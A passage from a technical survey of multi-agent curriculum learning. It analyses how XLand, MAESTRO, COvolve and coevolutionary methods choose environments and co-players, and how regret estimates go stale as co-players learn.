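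Most random combinations of world, game and co-players are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. The agent and a control policy that acts at random therefore each play ten episodes of every proposed task. The task enters training only if it passes all the tests in this table.

| What the test rules out | Condition for accepting the task | Example thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are too easy | The agent rarely scores above $m_s$ | Never above 450 in ten episodes |
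| Tasks that are too hard | The agent usually beats random play by a margin | At least 2 points better in all ten episodes |
| Tasks that need no skill | Random play has a low average return | Average below 5 |

Stooke and colleagues use the thresholds as examples to explain the tests. The thresholds can lead to different decisions for different co-players, even when the world and the goal, "hold the yellow sphere", stay the same. The returns below are invented.

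| Co-player | Random play's average return | Agent's returns | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 1 | 500 to 800 | Reject: too easy |
| Wants the sphere too and plays about as well | 0 | 100 to 400 | Accept |
| Always gets there first and keeps the sphere | 0 | 0 | Reject: too hard |

The filter therefore accounts for the co-player, but it uses returns rather than regret. Against the evenly matched co-player, it accepts the task whether a return of 200 is the best possible or far below it. In the bottom row, a better player might tag the co-player, removing it from the world for three seconds, and take the sphere. The agent's regret would then be high, but the filter rejects the task because this agent has never scored there.

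The researchers wrote the tests by hand but let the thresholds change during training. They used *population-based training*, in which several agents train side by side, each with its own thresholds. When one agent is clearly better than another, a copy of it replaces the weaker one. The copy keeps the better agent's network weights and current tasks but has slightly altered thresholds.

To decide which agent is better, Stooke and colleagues needed scores that they could compare across tasks. Holding the sphere for 300 steps may be excellent in a contested game and poor in an empty room. They therefore divided an agent's return by an estimate of the best return available. Write $c$ for a choice of co-players and their goals. The normalised score of policy $\pi$ on goal $g$ is then

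$$\frac{\min_{c}\ \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[R(\pi;\, g, c, w)\big]}{\max_{\pi'}\ \min_{c}\ \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[R(\pi';\, g, c, w)\big]}.$$

An agent's normalised score is what it earns against the worst choice of co-players, averaged over worlds, divided by the same quantity for the best mixture of the agents trained so far. The denominator is the equilibrium value of the game restricted to those agents. If the best mixture secures 400 and the agent secures 300, the agent's score is 0.75. If a later agent secures 500, the first agent's score drops to 0.6, even though its play hasn't changed.

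The comparison then uses each agent's scores from its worst game up to its median game. One agent counts as better only if it scores at least as high at every percentile in this range and higher at one or more. In practice, the later stages of training used the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles. An agent that excels at a few games and fails at the rest can't win the comparison.

The formula takes the worst case over co-players but the average over worlds, so a co-player that is dangerous on one map in ten barely lowers the normalised score. The score can therefore miss a bad pairing of map and co-player, even though the filter evaluates each pairing separately. The score affects the choice of tasks only indirectly, by determining which agent's thresholds are kept.

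Training ran for five generations. The co-player pool started with one agent that never moved and one that acted at random, and each generation added its best agent. From the third generation on, the filter increasingly selected stronger co-players and more competitive games, although it had not been set to favour either. In one experiment, removing the filter lowered the score at the 10th percentile by about 65%. This removed the selection of worlds, games and co-players together, so the result doesn't show how much the choice of co-players contributed.

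The test set combined each of 1,678 world-game pairs with the same seven co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of them, and the researchers found that the rest were impossible. This is strong evidence that the agent can handle many kinds of task, although a task counts towards the 95% even if the agent is rewarded in only one of its 900 time steps.

### One buffer per opponent

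MAESTRO also evaluates each map together with the co-player, but ranks the pairs by estimated regret. It trains only one student, which Samvelyan and colleagues count as an advantage over XLand because XLand's population-based training takes a lot of compute.

The co-players are frozen copies of the student, which the method saves at regular intervals and adds to the population. The populations were probably small. At the saving intervals the paper lists for its fictitious self-play baselines, a full training run would produce about 5 copies in laser tag and 11 in car racing.

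PLR keeps all its stored environments in one buffer, while MAESTRO keeps a separate buffer for each co-player. Each buffer holds up to 1,000 of the environments where the student's estimated regret against that co-player is highest. The hallway map can therefore rank near the top of the hiding opponent's buffer but be missing from the head-on attacker's.

Each episode begins with the choice of a co-player. The method looks up the highest estimated regret in every buffer and favours the co-player whose buffer contains the highest of all:

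$$c^* \in \arg\max_{c}\ \max_{\theta \in \Lambda(c)} \widehat{R}(\theta, c).$$

Here $\Lambda(c)$ is the buffer of co-player $c$ and $\widehat{R}$ is the estimated regret. In the previous section's made-up regret table, this rule picks $\pi_A$ because its entry for $\theta_1$ is 0.6, although $\pi_C$ has the highest average regret.

The favoured co-player doesn't get every game. All $N$ members of the population have a minimum probability of $\lambda/N$, and the favourite gets what remains:

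$$P(c^*) = 1 - (N-1)\,\frac{\lambda}{N}.$$

With $N = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the favourite appears in 91% of episodes and each of the others in 1%. The experiments used $\lambda = 0.1$ in both games.

The method then randomly chooses whether to replay a stored environment or try a new one, with a set probability that was one half in the experiments. For a replay, it samples an environment from the chosen co-player's buffer by score and staleness, as PLR does, and the student learns from the episode. Otherwise, a generator produces a random environment, and the student plays it against the chosen co-player without learning. The method estimates the student's regret and stores the environment in that co-player's buffer if this score is high enough.

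Since the student learns only from replays, about half of its episodes are used only to find environments, but it never trains on a map that the method hasn't already selected as worthwhile. Jiang and colleagues made the same tradeoff in their improved version of PLR. With a single map, the method reduces to a variant of prioritised fictitious self-play that chooses opponents by regret instead of win rate.

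The rule for choosing co-players compares buffers by their highest regret estimate, which tends to be too high when it is picked from many noisy estimates. Suppose every map in two co-players' buffers has a true regret of 0.3, and the estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest estimate will average about 0.62 in a full buffer of 1,000 maps and about 0.45 in a new buffer of ten. The co-player with the full buffer then gets most of the games, although the student has no more to learn from it than from the other.

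A map that scores highest by chance won't stay highest for long if each replay also updates its score, as in PLR. But a newly saved student starts with an empty buffer, so at first it is chosen only through its minimum share of episodes. In the example with ten co-players, it appears in one episode in a hundred until one of its maps scores higher than every map in the other buffers.

The separate buffers also don't improve the regret estimates. MAESTRO uses MaxMC in laser tag and PVL in car racing. Samvelyan attributes this choice to earlier single-agent results, in which MaxMC did better with sparse rewards and PVL worked well with frequent ones. Both estimators are less accurate when the student can't recognise its opponent. The laser tag agent has a memory, so it can adjust its predictions as it sees how the opponent plays. The racing agent sees only the last four frames, which tell it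 little about the other driver. Rutherford and colleagues later found that both estimators track learnability poorly, so *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* scores environments by learnability instead.

### The tournaments

Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO in two games.

| | Laser tag | Car racing |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 1 for tagging the opponent, who gets −1; the game then ends | For each of $n$ track tiles, $1000/n$ to the first car and $500/n$ to the second; −0.1 per time step |
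| What the agent sees | The 5×5 cells in front of it | An image of the track around its car, from above |
| Training environments | Square grids, 5 to 15 cells wide, up to 50% walls | Closed loops shaped by 12 random points |
| Training runs per method | 10 | 5 |
| Length of a run | About 1 billion steps | About 40 million steps |
| Test environments | 13 maps designed by people | 21 Formula 1 tracks |
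| Test games per pair of methods | 6,500 | 2,625 |

Laser tag is a zero-sum game. Car racing is competitive but not strictly zero-sum, because the second car to reach a tile earns half as much as the first, and both cars lose reward if they drive slowly. The theorem about MAESTRO's equilibrium covers only zero-sum games, so the racing results show how the method performs where the theorem doesn't apply.

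The six baselines chose environments and opponents separately. They combined two ways of choosing environments, domain randomisation and PLR, with three ways of choosing opponents: self-play, fictitious self-play and prioritised fictitious self-play. The researchers also tuned the baselines. For prioritised fictitious self-play, they had to add a small constant to every opponent's probability, because otherwise an opponent that lost all its games in the first encounter would never have been selected again. MAESTRO's minimum share has the same purpose.

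In the tests, agents trained with each method played agents trained with every other method on environments that none of them had seen in training. Agents from each training run of one method played agents from every run of the other, with five episodes per map.

In laser tag, the self-play methods led early on, which Samvelyan and colleagues attribute to those methods' more frequent updates. MAESTRO soon overtook them and finished with the highest average return. In car racing, it beat each of the six baselines on average across the tracks, and its cars spent less time on the grass. The PLR baselines also did better in car racing than those with domain randomisation, so choosing the tracks helped even without matching them to opponents.

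The paper presents these results as charts with means and standard errors and gives no win rates in the text. The evidence is also less precise than the number of test games suggests, because a few lucky training runs could affect hundreds of games. The 6,500 laser tag games between two methods involve only ten trained agents on each side, and the racing games only five.

A tournament average also depends on who takes part, as with the duplicate co-players in the previous section. All the entrants here learned with the same algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), by playing against either copies of themselves or their own past versions. The tournaments therefore show that MAESTRO's agents do well against unfamiliar opponents trained in similar ways. They included no human players, hand-written strategies or opponents trained specifically to exploit MAESTRO's agents.

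### Matches against specialists

MAESTRO's agents also played *specialists*, agents that had trained on a single test environment for the same number of updates. Each of four laser tag maps and three Formula 1 tracks had its own specialists. MAESTRO's agents had never trained on these environments but beat the specialists on average.

This is surprising, since a specialist spent its whole training budget on one map. A likely explanation is that it also learned to rely on the habits of its training opponents. Lanctot and colleagues had earlier found this kind of dependence in laser tag. Samvelyan and colleagues also suggest that their approach can help with overfitting to co-players.

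The result doesn't show that joint selection caused the student to beat the specialists. A student trained on thousands of random maps against a varied population might also beat them, however the maps and opponents were paired. Testing the strongest baseline against the specialists on the same maps would separate the benefit of broad training from the benefit of selecting maps and opponents together.

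### Evidence for choosing co-players by regret

Samvelyan and colleagues tested joint selection more directly by replacing the rule for choosing co-players while keeping the separate buffers. One variant, MAESTRO-R, picked co-players uniformly at random, and another, MAESTRO-P, picked them by win rate, as prioritised fictitious self-play does. Over ten training runs each, the original method learned faster and produced more robust agents than either variant.

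The comparison with MAESTRO-P is more informative. Both versions concentrate on difficult co-players, but MAESTRO-P ranks them by win rate, which pools all the maps on which the student has met an opponent. An opponent that beats the student on one kind of map and loses everywhere else therefore gets a low priority under MAESTRO-P, although the original rule can rank it first because of a single map. The result suggests that such cases are common enough to matter, at least in this experiment.

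The ablation does not show how much the separate buffers contribute, because it compares only the three versions of MAESTRO. Matches between MAESTRO-P and the baseline that combines PLR with prioritised fictitious self-play would come close to isolating the buffers' effect, since both choose opponents in the same way but the baseline keeps all its maps in one buffer. The total storage would also have to be equal, because in laser tag the PLR baselines could store 4,000 maps in total, while MAESTRO could store 1,000 for each co-player.

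### The measured regret landscapes

To check whether regret depends on the pair, the researchers drew 16 random environments for both games and estimated the regret of a MAESTRO student at the end of training in each one, against every co-player in the population. The results form a grid like the made-up regret table, but with measured values. In both games, as in that table, choosing the environment and co-player separately would have missed the best pair.

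Noise alone could also produce this pattern. If all pairs had the same true regret and the estimates differed only by chance, the highest value would usually fall outside the crossing of the best row and the best column, because that crossing is only one of the many pairs that 16 environments and a handful of co-players can form. Replaying the same pairs would help distinguish noise from a real interaction, which would put roughly the same pairs on top again. The estimates are also MaxMC and PVL scores, which can differ between co-players for reasons unrelated to regret.

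The ablation strengthens the evidence from the grids that the interaction is real. If the differences between pairs were mostly noise, choosing co-players by their highest-scoring map should have brought little benefit over choosing them by win rate. Neither result measures the size of the interaction, which would require training approximate best responses for a sample of pairs and comparing their returns with the student's.

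### How better opponents changed the maps

The maps that MAESTRO selected changed during training in a way that fits the idea that a map's value depends on the opponents. In laser tag, the selected maps had more and more walls. At first they also became larger, as the student learned to navigate mazes. After more capable opponents joined the population, the larger mazes gave lower regret and the curriculum moved to smaller grids.

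Samvelyan and colleagues attribute the preference for small, dense maps to the combination of skills these maps require. The student still has to navigate a maze, but it meets the opponent sooner and more often. The opening example of hallways and hiders suggests another reason. Against an opponent that wanders aimlessly, a large maze tests whether the student can find it, and a student that can't misses a win that a best response would get. A capable opponent comes looking for the student, so being bad at searching matters less.

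Discounting also reduces the regret in large mazes. With the discount factor of 0.995 used in laser tag, a tag after 50 steps is worth 0.78 and a tag after 200 steps only 0.37. The returns of good and poor players can therefore differ less when the players meet later.

The PLR baselines also selected maps with many walls, but they did not move to smaller grids as much. Their opponents improved during training too, so stronger opponents alone don't seem to explain the shift. The difference plausibly arises because a shared buffer mixes scores from different opponents. A large maze that scored highly against a weak opponent can stay in the buffer even when it has almost no training value against the current one.

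In car racing, both MAESTRO and the PLR baselines increasingly selected tracks with many indentations and enclosed areas. MAESTRO also gradually shifted toward tracks with less extreme winding sections. The researchers suggest that these tracks have more stretches where the cars can compete without losing much of their overall return.

These observations don't prove that the opponents caused the change, because the student was improving at the same time. The regret of a large maze also falls when the student learns to search it properly. To separate the two causes, one could freeze a student and score the same maps against early and late opponents. If the large mazes lost value only against the late opponents, the explanation by Samvelyan and colleagues would be much stronger.

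### Few successors in competitive games

As of October 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated MAESTRO, and few newer methods for competitive games choose maps and opponents as pairs. The evidence for joint selection in such games therefore still comes largely from one research group's experiments with two games, each with two players. Long training times may be part of the reason. A laser tag run took about 7 days on one graphics processor, and a racing run took about 15. The main comparison covered seven methods and took roughly 1,000 processor-days, not counting the search for good settings.

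Samvelyan's thesis also presents MADRID, a related method that searches for situations in simulated football where a trained agent does badly. It divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball and keeps a separate set of situations for each of several reference policies. In each step, it alters a stored situation, estimates the agent's regret relative to the reference policy and keeps the new version if the regret is higher. Samvelyan reports that this method found varied weaknesses in TiZero, a trained football agent. Like MAESTRO, MADRID searches over pairs, but each pair consists of a situation and a reference policy. It tests an agent after training and doesn't choose the agent's training opponents.

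Separate selection is still common in recent training methods. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) trains a learner against a league of up to eight snapshots of itself and one permanent, strong opponent. It weights each opponent by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the learner's estimated win rate against that opponent over their last 32 games, and mixes in a 10% uniform share. It draws maps with fixed probabilities of one half for one map and one quarter for each of two others.

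Such a league can't distinguish a balanced opponent from one whose strength depends on the map. Suppose the learner always beats an opponent on the most common map, which makes up half the games, and always loses to it on the other two. The pooled win rate is 50%, which gives the opponent the highest possible weight. But the outcome is certain on every map, and the learner has little left to learn from winning again on the most common one. A separate win rate for each pair of opponent and map would show this with only three numbers per opponent instead of one, but each estimate would rest on fewer games.

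Two other recent methods make the environment the adversary. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both the environments and the policies as code. Each round produces several variations of the last environment and tests an equilibrium mixture of earlier policies on each. The variation with the lowest expected return becomes the next environment. The mixture resembles MAESTRO's population, but it takes the place of the student, not the opponent. Because the rule minimises return instead of maximising regret, it would favour an unsolvable environment unless something else ruled it out.

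*Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) trains an attacker that creates challenges for a team of learning defenders. The difficulty comes from the contest between the two sides, so the curriculum adapts without a list of stored maps. Neither method has to match a map with a separately chosen opponent, as MAESTRO does, so their results can't show whether such matching helps.

Recent evidence also suggests that training against a population of past selves doesn't always improve results. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compares training against the current policy (ordinary self-play) with training against saved earlier versions in a card game. Against the strongest of three fixed test strategies, agents trained with PPO won 43.5% of games after ordinary self-play and 40.6% after training against saved versions. Ordinary self-play also did better against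 the two weaker strategies and with a second learning algorithm. The paper attributes this to saved versions offering more variety but putting less pressure on the learner to improve.

The card game result doesn't contradict MAESTRO's, because the card game has no maps to choose and its saved opponents were not ranked by regret. It fits the early phase of the laser tag experiment, when the self-play methods were ahead. A joint curriculum has to make up for the games it spends on old opponents and on trying out new maps. In laser tag it did so within a billion steps, but a shorter run could have ended with self-play ahead.

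## How scores go out of date as co-players learn

A curriculum that replays environments scores a map after one game and may not return to it for thousands of episodes. By then the score is out of date, because the student plays differently and, in most multi-agent training, so do the other agents. Samvelyan and colleagues highlight this problem in combining PLR with self-play, where the regret estimates become inaccurate because the co-players keep learning.

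### Three kinds of drift

With several co-players, an environment's average score at episode $t$ is

$$S_t(\theta) = \sum_c w_{c,t}\,\big[V(\text{best response};\ \theta, c_t) - V(\text{student}_t;\ \theta, c_t)\big].$$

Everything with a subscript $t$ can change after the curriculum has stored the score. *Student drift* changes only the second value in the brackets. *Co-player drift* changes both values, because a change in how a co-player plays also changes what a best response can earn. *Population drift* changes the weights $w_{c,t}$, for instance when a new co-player joins, which can change the score even if no player has learned anything.

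The invented numbers below follow one map through all three, with equal weights on the co-players.

| Change since the curriculum stored the score | Regret against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.2 | – | 0.40 |
| The student improves against A | 0.4 | 0.2 | – | 0.30 |
| B learns to hide | 0.4 | 0.6 | – | 0.50 |
| C, a near-perfect player, joins | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.33 |

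The 0.07 drop from the stored average to the last one understates the drift, because it combines changes of −0.10, +0.20 and −0.17. The map is now most useful against B instead of A.

Single-agent methods account only for changes in the student. PLR updates a map's score at every replay, and its staleness term brings back maps the student hasn't played for a long time. Neither step records which co-players were on the map.

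PLR originally scored a map by the size of the student's prediction errors, which works only if nothing but the student changes. When a co-player changes tactics, the student's predictions also go wrong, so a map can get a high score even though the student has nothing left to learn there. Jiang and colleagues also want scores to fall as the student revisits a map, because otherwise the curriculum can get stuck on a few maps. But practice may never lower the score if an opponent keeps switching tactics.

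In self-play, the student and its opponent use the same network, so every training update causes both student drift and co-player drift.

### A maximum that no longer applies

MaxMC scores a map by the highest return the student has ever earned there, minus the return the student now predicts. Jiang and colleagues use the highest return because it doesn't depend on the student's current policy, which removes some of the bias in Positive Value Loss. But a co-player can make that old return impossible to earn again. Using the highest return makes sense in a single-agent maze, where a student that once reached the exit for a return of 0.9 can still do so because the exit is still there.

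Suppose the student once earned 1.0 on a map against a weak opponent. Against the current opponent it earns 0.2, which is the most it can earn. This made-up example is simplified so that there is no discounting and the student makes the same prediction at every step.

| Stage | Best possible return | Student's return | Student's prediction | Highest return so far | MaxMC | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
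| The student has mastered the map against the weak opponent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| The strong opponent has just arrived | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| The student's predictions have caught up | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |

True regret is zero throughout. The score nevertheless climbs to 0.8, and it does so because the student's predictions have become *more* accurate.

Replaying the map doesn't correct its score, because no new game can lower the maximum. The staleness term would bring the map back, but the method would compute 0.8 again. If the only other stored map has a true regret of 0.5 and a correct score, PLR's rank weighting gives the exhausted map two thirds of the score-based replays.

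Underestimates are easier to correct. If the strong opponent comes first and the weak one later, the highest return so far is 0.2, although 1.0 is now possible. MaxMC is then zero while the regret is 0.8, but a single good game raises the maximum. Overestimates aren't corrected this way, so they tend to accumulate in the buffer.

A curriculum could erase the maximum whenever the co-player changes, but if the co-player learns a little after every game, there is no obvious time to do this. The curriculum could instead take the maximum over recent games only, but this risks losing the rare successes that make MaxMC useful when rewards are sparse.

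Positive Value Loss uses only the latest episode, so it has no old maximum, but it still relies on predictions that go out of date. When an opponent suddenly gets stronger, the student does worse than predicted and the score drops towards zero, even though a better reply to the new opponent may well exist.

### What it costs to keep scores current

The remedies address different kinds of drift.

| Remedy | Student drift | Co-player drift | Population drift | Main cost |
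|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay old maps to re-score them | Reduces it | Reduces it, unless the score contains an old maximum | Reduces it | Games on maps with low scores |
| Freeze past co-players | No effect | Removes it | Adds some with every new copy | Games against outdated opponents |
| Keep a separate score for each co-player | No effect | No effect by itself | Removes it for co-players that already have scores | Many more scores to measure |
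| Re-measure every pair | Removes it | Removes it | Removes it | Games for every pair, every time |

Re-scoring through the staleness coefficient is easy to add to PLR but slow. Suppose a buffer holds 4,000 maps, half of all episodes are replays, and the coefficient $\rho$ is 0.1. Then 5% of episodes go to maps chosen because their scores are old, and re-scoring the whole buffer takes about 80,000 episodes. If the opponent changes noticeably every 10,000 episodes, many scores were measured against an opponent several versions old. Raising $\rho$ to 0.5 shortens the round to 16,000 episodes, but half of the replays then ignore the scores. The staleness term also counts only elapsed episodes, so it treats a map the same whether its opponent has changed completely or not at all.

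Freezing past co-players makes the best response's return constant for each map and co-player. If a student then does better against a frozen opponent, the improvement comes from the student or from chance. Saved copies are therefore useful for measurement as well as for preventing cycles. The drawback is that the newest opponent always dates from the last save.

If the curriculum keeps a separate score for each co-player, it can recompute the average for any weights without playing more games. In the first table, the regrets of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.0 average 0.33 with equal weights and 0.50 if C gets no weight. MAESTRO combines separate scores with frozen co-players, so its scores go out of date mainly through student drift. A new co-player still starts with no scores.

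The number of scores is the number of environments times the number of co-players. The table assumes 1,000 maps and 100 games for each pair of map and co-player. With 100 games, the standard error of a win rate near one half is about 5 percentage points.

| Co-players | Pairs | Games to measure every pair once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
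| 50 | 50,000 | 5,000,000 |

The student keeps learning, so all these measurements start to go out of date at once. The problem is worse in games with more players because there are more combinations of co-players to measure. In a four-player game, ten policies can fill the other three seats in 220 ways if a policy can appear more than once, so 1,000 maps give 220,000 combinations.

*COvolve* measures all pairs, which is feasible because its populations are small. In each round, its language models write several candidate policies and environments, but only one of each joins the permanent store. The method tests the stored policies in the stored environments, with 100 episodes per pair, and enters the success rates $m_{ij}$ of policy $i$ in environment $j$ in a payoff matrix. It then finds the mixture of policies with the best worst-case result:

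$$p^* = \arg\max_{p}\ \min_j\ \sum_i p_i\, m_{ij}.$$

Suppose an old policy succeeds in 100% of episodes in an old environment and 20% in a new one, while a new policy succeeds in 40% and 90%. Using only the new policy gives a worst-case success rate of 40%, and choosing between the two with equal probability raises it to 55%. The best mixture uses the old policy 38% of the time and succeeds in 63% of episodes in both environments.

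After $k$ rounds there are about $k^2$ policy-environment pairs. At 100 episodes per pair, ten policies and ten environments need 10,000 episodes, and fifty of each need 250,000. The published procedure evaluates every pair in every round, but the stored programs never change, so only pairs that include the new policy or the new environment need fresh games. Old scores can't be reused this way for a neural network that is still training, because each update slightly changes its policy.

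In the experiments, the latest policy got worse at earlier environments, while the equilibrium mixture kept its performance across the stored set. The evidence is thin, since the main results come from one representative run, with a second in the appendix. Each run creates its own environments, so averaging across runs would mix different tests. On three unseen maze benchmarks, the latest policy and the mixture both got perfect scores. In an unseen town in a driving simulator, the latest policy averaged 0.62 over two runs and the mixture averaged 0.71. A uniform mixture of all policies did worst everywhere, scoring 0.13 in the town, so keeping old policies helped only with suitable weights.

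*COvolve* relies on hand-written solvability checks to keep its low-return rule from favouring impossible environments. These checks would be harder to write if solvability also depended on a co-player.

### The same problem in coevolution

Researchers in coevolutionary computation encountered the problem of outdated scores long before curricula for learning agents existed. They evolve populations of programs against each other, and a program's *fitness*, which determines whether it reproduces, depends on its results against current rivals. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting dynamic using the Red Queen hypothesis from biology. According to this hypothesis, organisms must keep evolving just to maintain their relative fitness, because their rivals evolve too.

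Relative scores can't measure progress. A student in self-play wins about half its games throughout training, whether it is improving steadily, has stopped learning or is cycling through the same strategies. Only tests against a fixed set of opponents can distinguish these cases.

When an opponent's strategy cycles, an outdated score can become accurate again. For example, if the opponent switches from hiding to attacking and back, a map's score from the first hiding phase is wrong during the attacking phase and right again afterward. A curriculum that stores only one score per map will have overwritten that score by then, but one that keeps frozen copies of the opponent, with separate scores for each, will still have it.

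*Disengagement* is a different failure. When one population wins every game, all its members have the same fitness, and so do all the losers. Selection then has no effect within either population, and both drift. Similarly, if the student in a curriculum loses every game, learnability is zero on every map, and AlphaStar's hard weighting $(1-x)^p$ gives every opponent the same weight. True regret may still be high and may differ greatly between maps, but neither score reflects this.

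Rosin and Belew proposed the *hall of fame* in 1997, mainly as a remedy for forgetting. The best member of a population enters a permanent store at the end of each generation, and later candidates play a sample of the stored rivals as well as the current ones. A candidate that can no longer beat an old strategy then loses fitness, even if no current rival uses that strategy. Sampling keeps the number of games per candidate constant as the store grows, but makes fitness noisier. Saved copies in fictitious self-play have much the same function, although trainers usually save them at fixed intervals rather than for their strength.

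Cartlidge and Bullock's *reduced virulence*, from 2004, targets disengagement. They think of one population as parasites, and a parasite that always wins leaves its hosts nothing to adapt to. Their method therefore stops rewarding parasites for winning as often as possible. Let $x$ be a parasite's score divided by the best score in its generation, and let $v$, between 0.5 and 1, be the virulence. Its fitness is

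$$f(x) = \frac{2x}{v} - \frac{x^2}{v^2},$$

which peaks at $x = v$.

| Relative score $x$ | $v = 1$ | $v = 0.75$ | $v = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

At $v = 0.5$ the formula becomes $4x(1-x)$. If the best parasite wins all its games, $x$ is the ordinary win rate and the fitness is four times learnability. But if the best parasite wins only 40% of its games, it still has $x = 1$ and gets no fitness, even though it is not too strong for its hosts. The right virulence therefore depends on how evenly matched the populations are, which changes as they evolve.

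### Training against a growing history

*Digital Red Queen* tests the value of old opponents in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make each other crash. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new warriors and alters existing ones. In each round, an evolutionary search looks for a warrior that does well in a battle against all previous champions, and the best one found becomes the next champion.

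In a battle among $N$ warriors, the survivors at each moment share $N$ units of fitness spread evenly over the battle. If two warriors fight and one crashes halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 and the other gets 0.5. The same program can therefore have a different fitness in every round, depending on which other programs are in memory. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this makes averaging fitness across rounds questionable, and they use such averages only as a rough guide to which designs work.

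They first evolved warriors against a single fixed opponent, repeating this for each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written ones. A single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% on average, so most had specialised in the opponent they trained against.

They then ran the full method from 96 starting warriors and varied $K$, the number of previous champions that a new warrior had to face. To measure progress independently of current rivals, they tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors. For every value of $K$, champions on average beat or tied a larger share of these warriors as the rounds went on. Raising $K$ from 1 to 10 cut the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among three warriors by 77%.

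The reduction in cycles is the clearest evidence that a long history of opponents helps. The rise in general ability is weaker evidence because it also occurred when warriors faced only the latest champion, so a changing opponent may have been enough to produce it. Every search also started from all earlier champions, whatever $K$ was, so old strategies were never entirely lost.

Independent runs gradually produced warriors with similar results against the human opponents, although their code remained just as varied. Within a run, behaviour changed less and less. Kumar and colleagues expected part of this slowdown, because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opposition. If opponents are weighted equally, the tenth has a tenth of the influence and the hundredth has a hundredth. A long history therefore makes scores more stable but slower to reflect a dangerous new opponent. Core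 War has no maps to choose, so the experiment can't show how the value of environments would have changed during a run.

### Co-players that respond to the student

Freezing a co-player fixes its policy, but a policy with memory can still react to the student during a match. For example, a language model's replies depend on the conversation so far, even when its weights are fixed.

Regret covers such reactions if the best response actually plays the match. It goes wrong if someone takes the co-player's recorded moves and asks how much more the student could have earned against those. The result is known as *external regret*. For a student that plays $a_t$ while the co-player plays $b_t$, with reward $u$, it is

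$$\max_a\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(a, b_t) - u(a_t, b_t)\big].$$

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, propose *repeated policy regret* instead. They define it with losses. In terms of returns, with $\varphi$ for the co-player's rule for responding to the history of play, it is

$$\max_{\hat\pi \in \mathcal{C}}\ U_T(\hat\pi, \varphi) - U_T(\pi, \varphi).$$

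Here $U_T$ is the expected total return over $T$ rounds and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of alternatives to the student's policy $\pi$. The co-player's moves may now differ between the two terms.

Their example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both players earn 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the other earns 0. The co-player uses *tit-for-tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The student does the same, so both cooperate throughout. For 100 rounds, the returns are:

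| Student's behaviour | Return if the co-player's moves stayed the same | Actual return |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 60 | 60 |
| Always defect | 100 | 20.8 |
| Cooperate, then defect in the last round | 60.4 | 60.4 |

External regret is 40 and grows with the length of the game, which suggests that the student should defect. If it did, it would lose almost two thirds of its return. Repeated policy regret is 0.4 however long the game is. A curriculum that used external regret would rate this co-player as very useful for training and push the student towards worse play.

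MaxMC avoids this error when it keeps a separate maximum for a frozen co-player, because that maximum comes from a match in which the co-player actually responded.

Some co-players also adapt between matches. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) considers adversaries whose policy in each episode depends on the learner's last $m$ policies. Once the learner has used the same policy for $m$ episodes, the adversary's response settles. *Policy regret* compares the learner with the best fixed policy, where that policy faces the adversary's settled response to it. If $m$ is 20, the adversary's behavior in the first 19 episodes with a new student policy still depends partly on earlier student policies, so a score from any one of those episodes can be misleading.

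With other co-players, regret can stay high even when there is nothing left to learn. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) illustrates this with two players, Alice and Bob. The table shows Alice's reward.

| | Bob plays $b_1$ | Bob plays $b_2$ | Bob plays $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays $a_1$ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice plays $a_2$ | 0 | 2 | 1 |

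One version of Bob plays $b_1$ until Alice first plays $a_2$, then plays $b_3$ forever. Another plays $b_2$ until Alice first plays $a_1$, then also plays $b_3$ forever. Alice could average 2 against either if she knew which one she was facing. But she can find out only by playing, and her first move would make one of the two versions switch to $b_3$ permanently. The best average she can guarantee is 1.5, by picking one action at random and sticking to it. Her regret of 0.5 comes from not knowing which Bob she faces, so training can't remove it if each match starts with a new, unknown Bob.

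More forgiving partners can also be a problem if they adapt slowly. Suppose Bob uses fictitious play and responds to the average of everything Alice has done. If she has played $a_1$ for 1,000 rounds and then switches to $a_2$, she has to play it 1,001 times before he follows. A test of 500 rounds would give $a_2$ an average reward of 0, although it earns 2 in the long run. The test has to be longer the more rounds they have already played together.

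Loftin and Oliehoek prove that no learning algorithm can overcome this in general. They consider partners who never hold a permanent grudge, so that any fixed action eventually earns the same long-run average whatever happened before. In a game where two players score 1 for choosing the same of $N$ actions, every algorithm for Alice still has some such partner against whom her average regret is at least

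$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[\frac{N-2}{N} - \delta\Big]^2,$$

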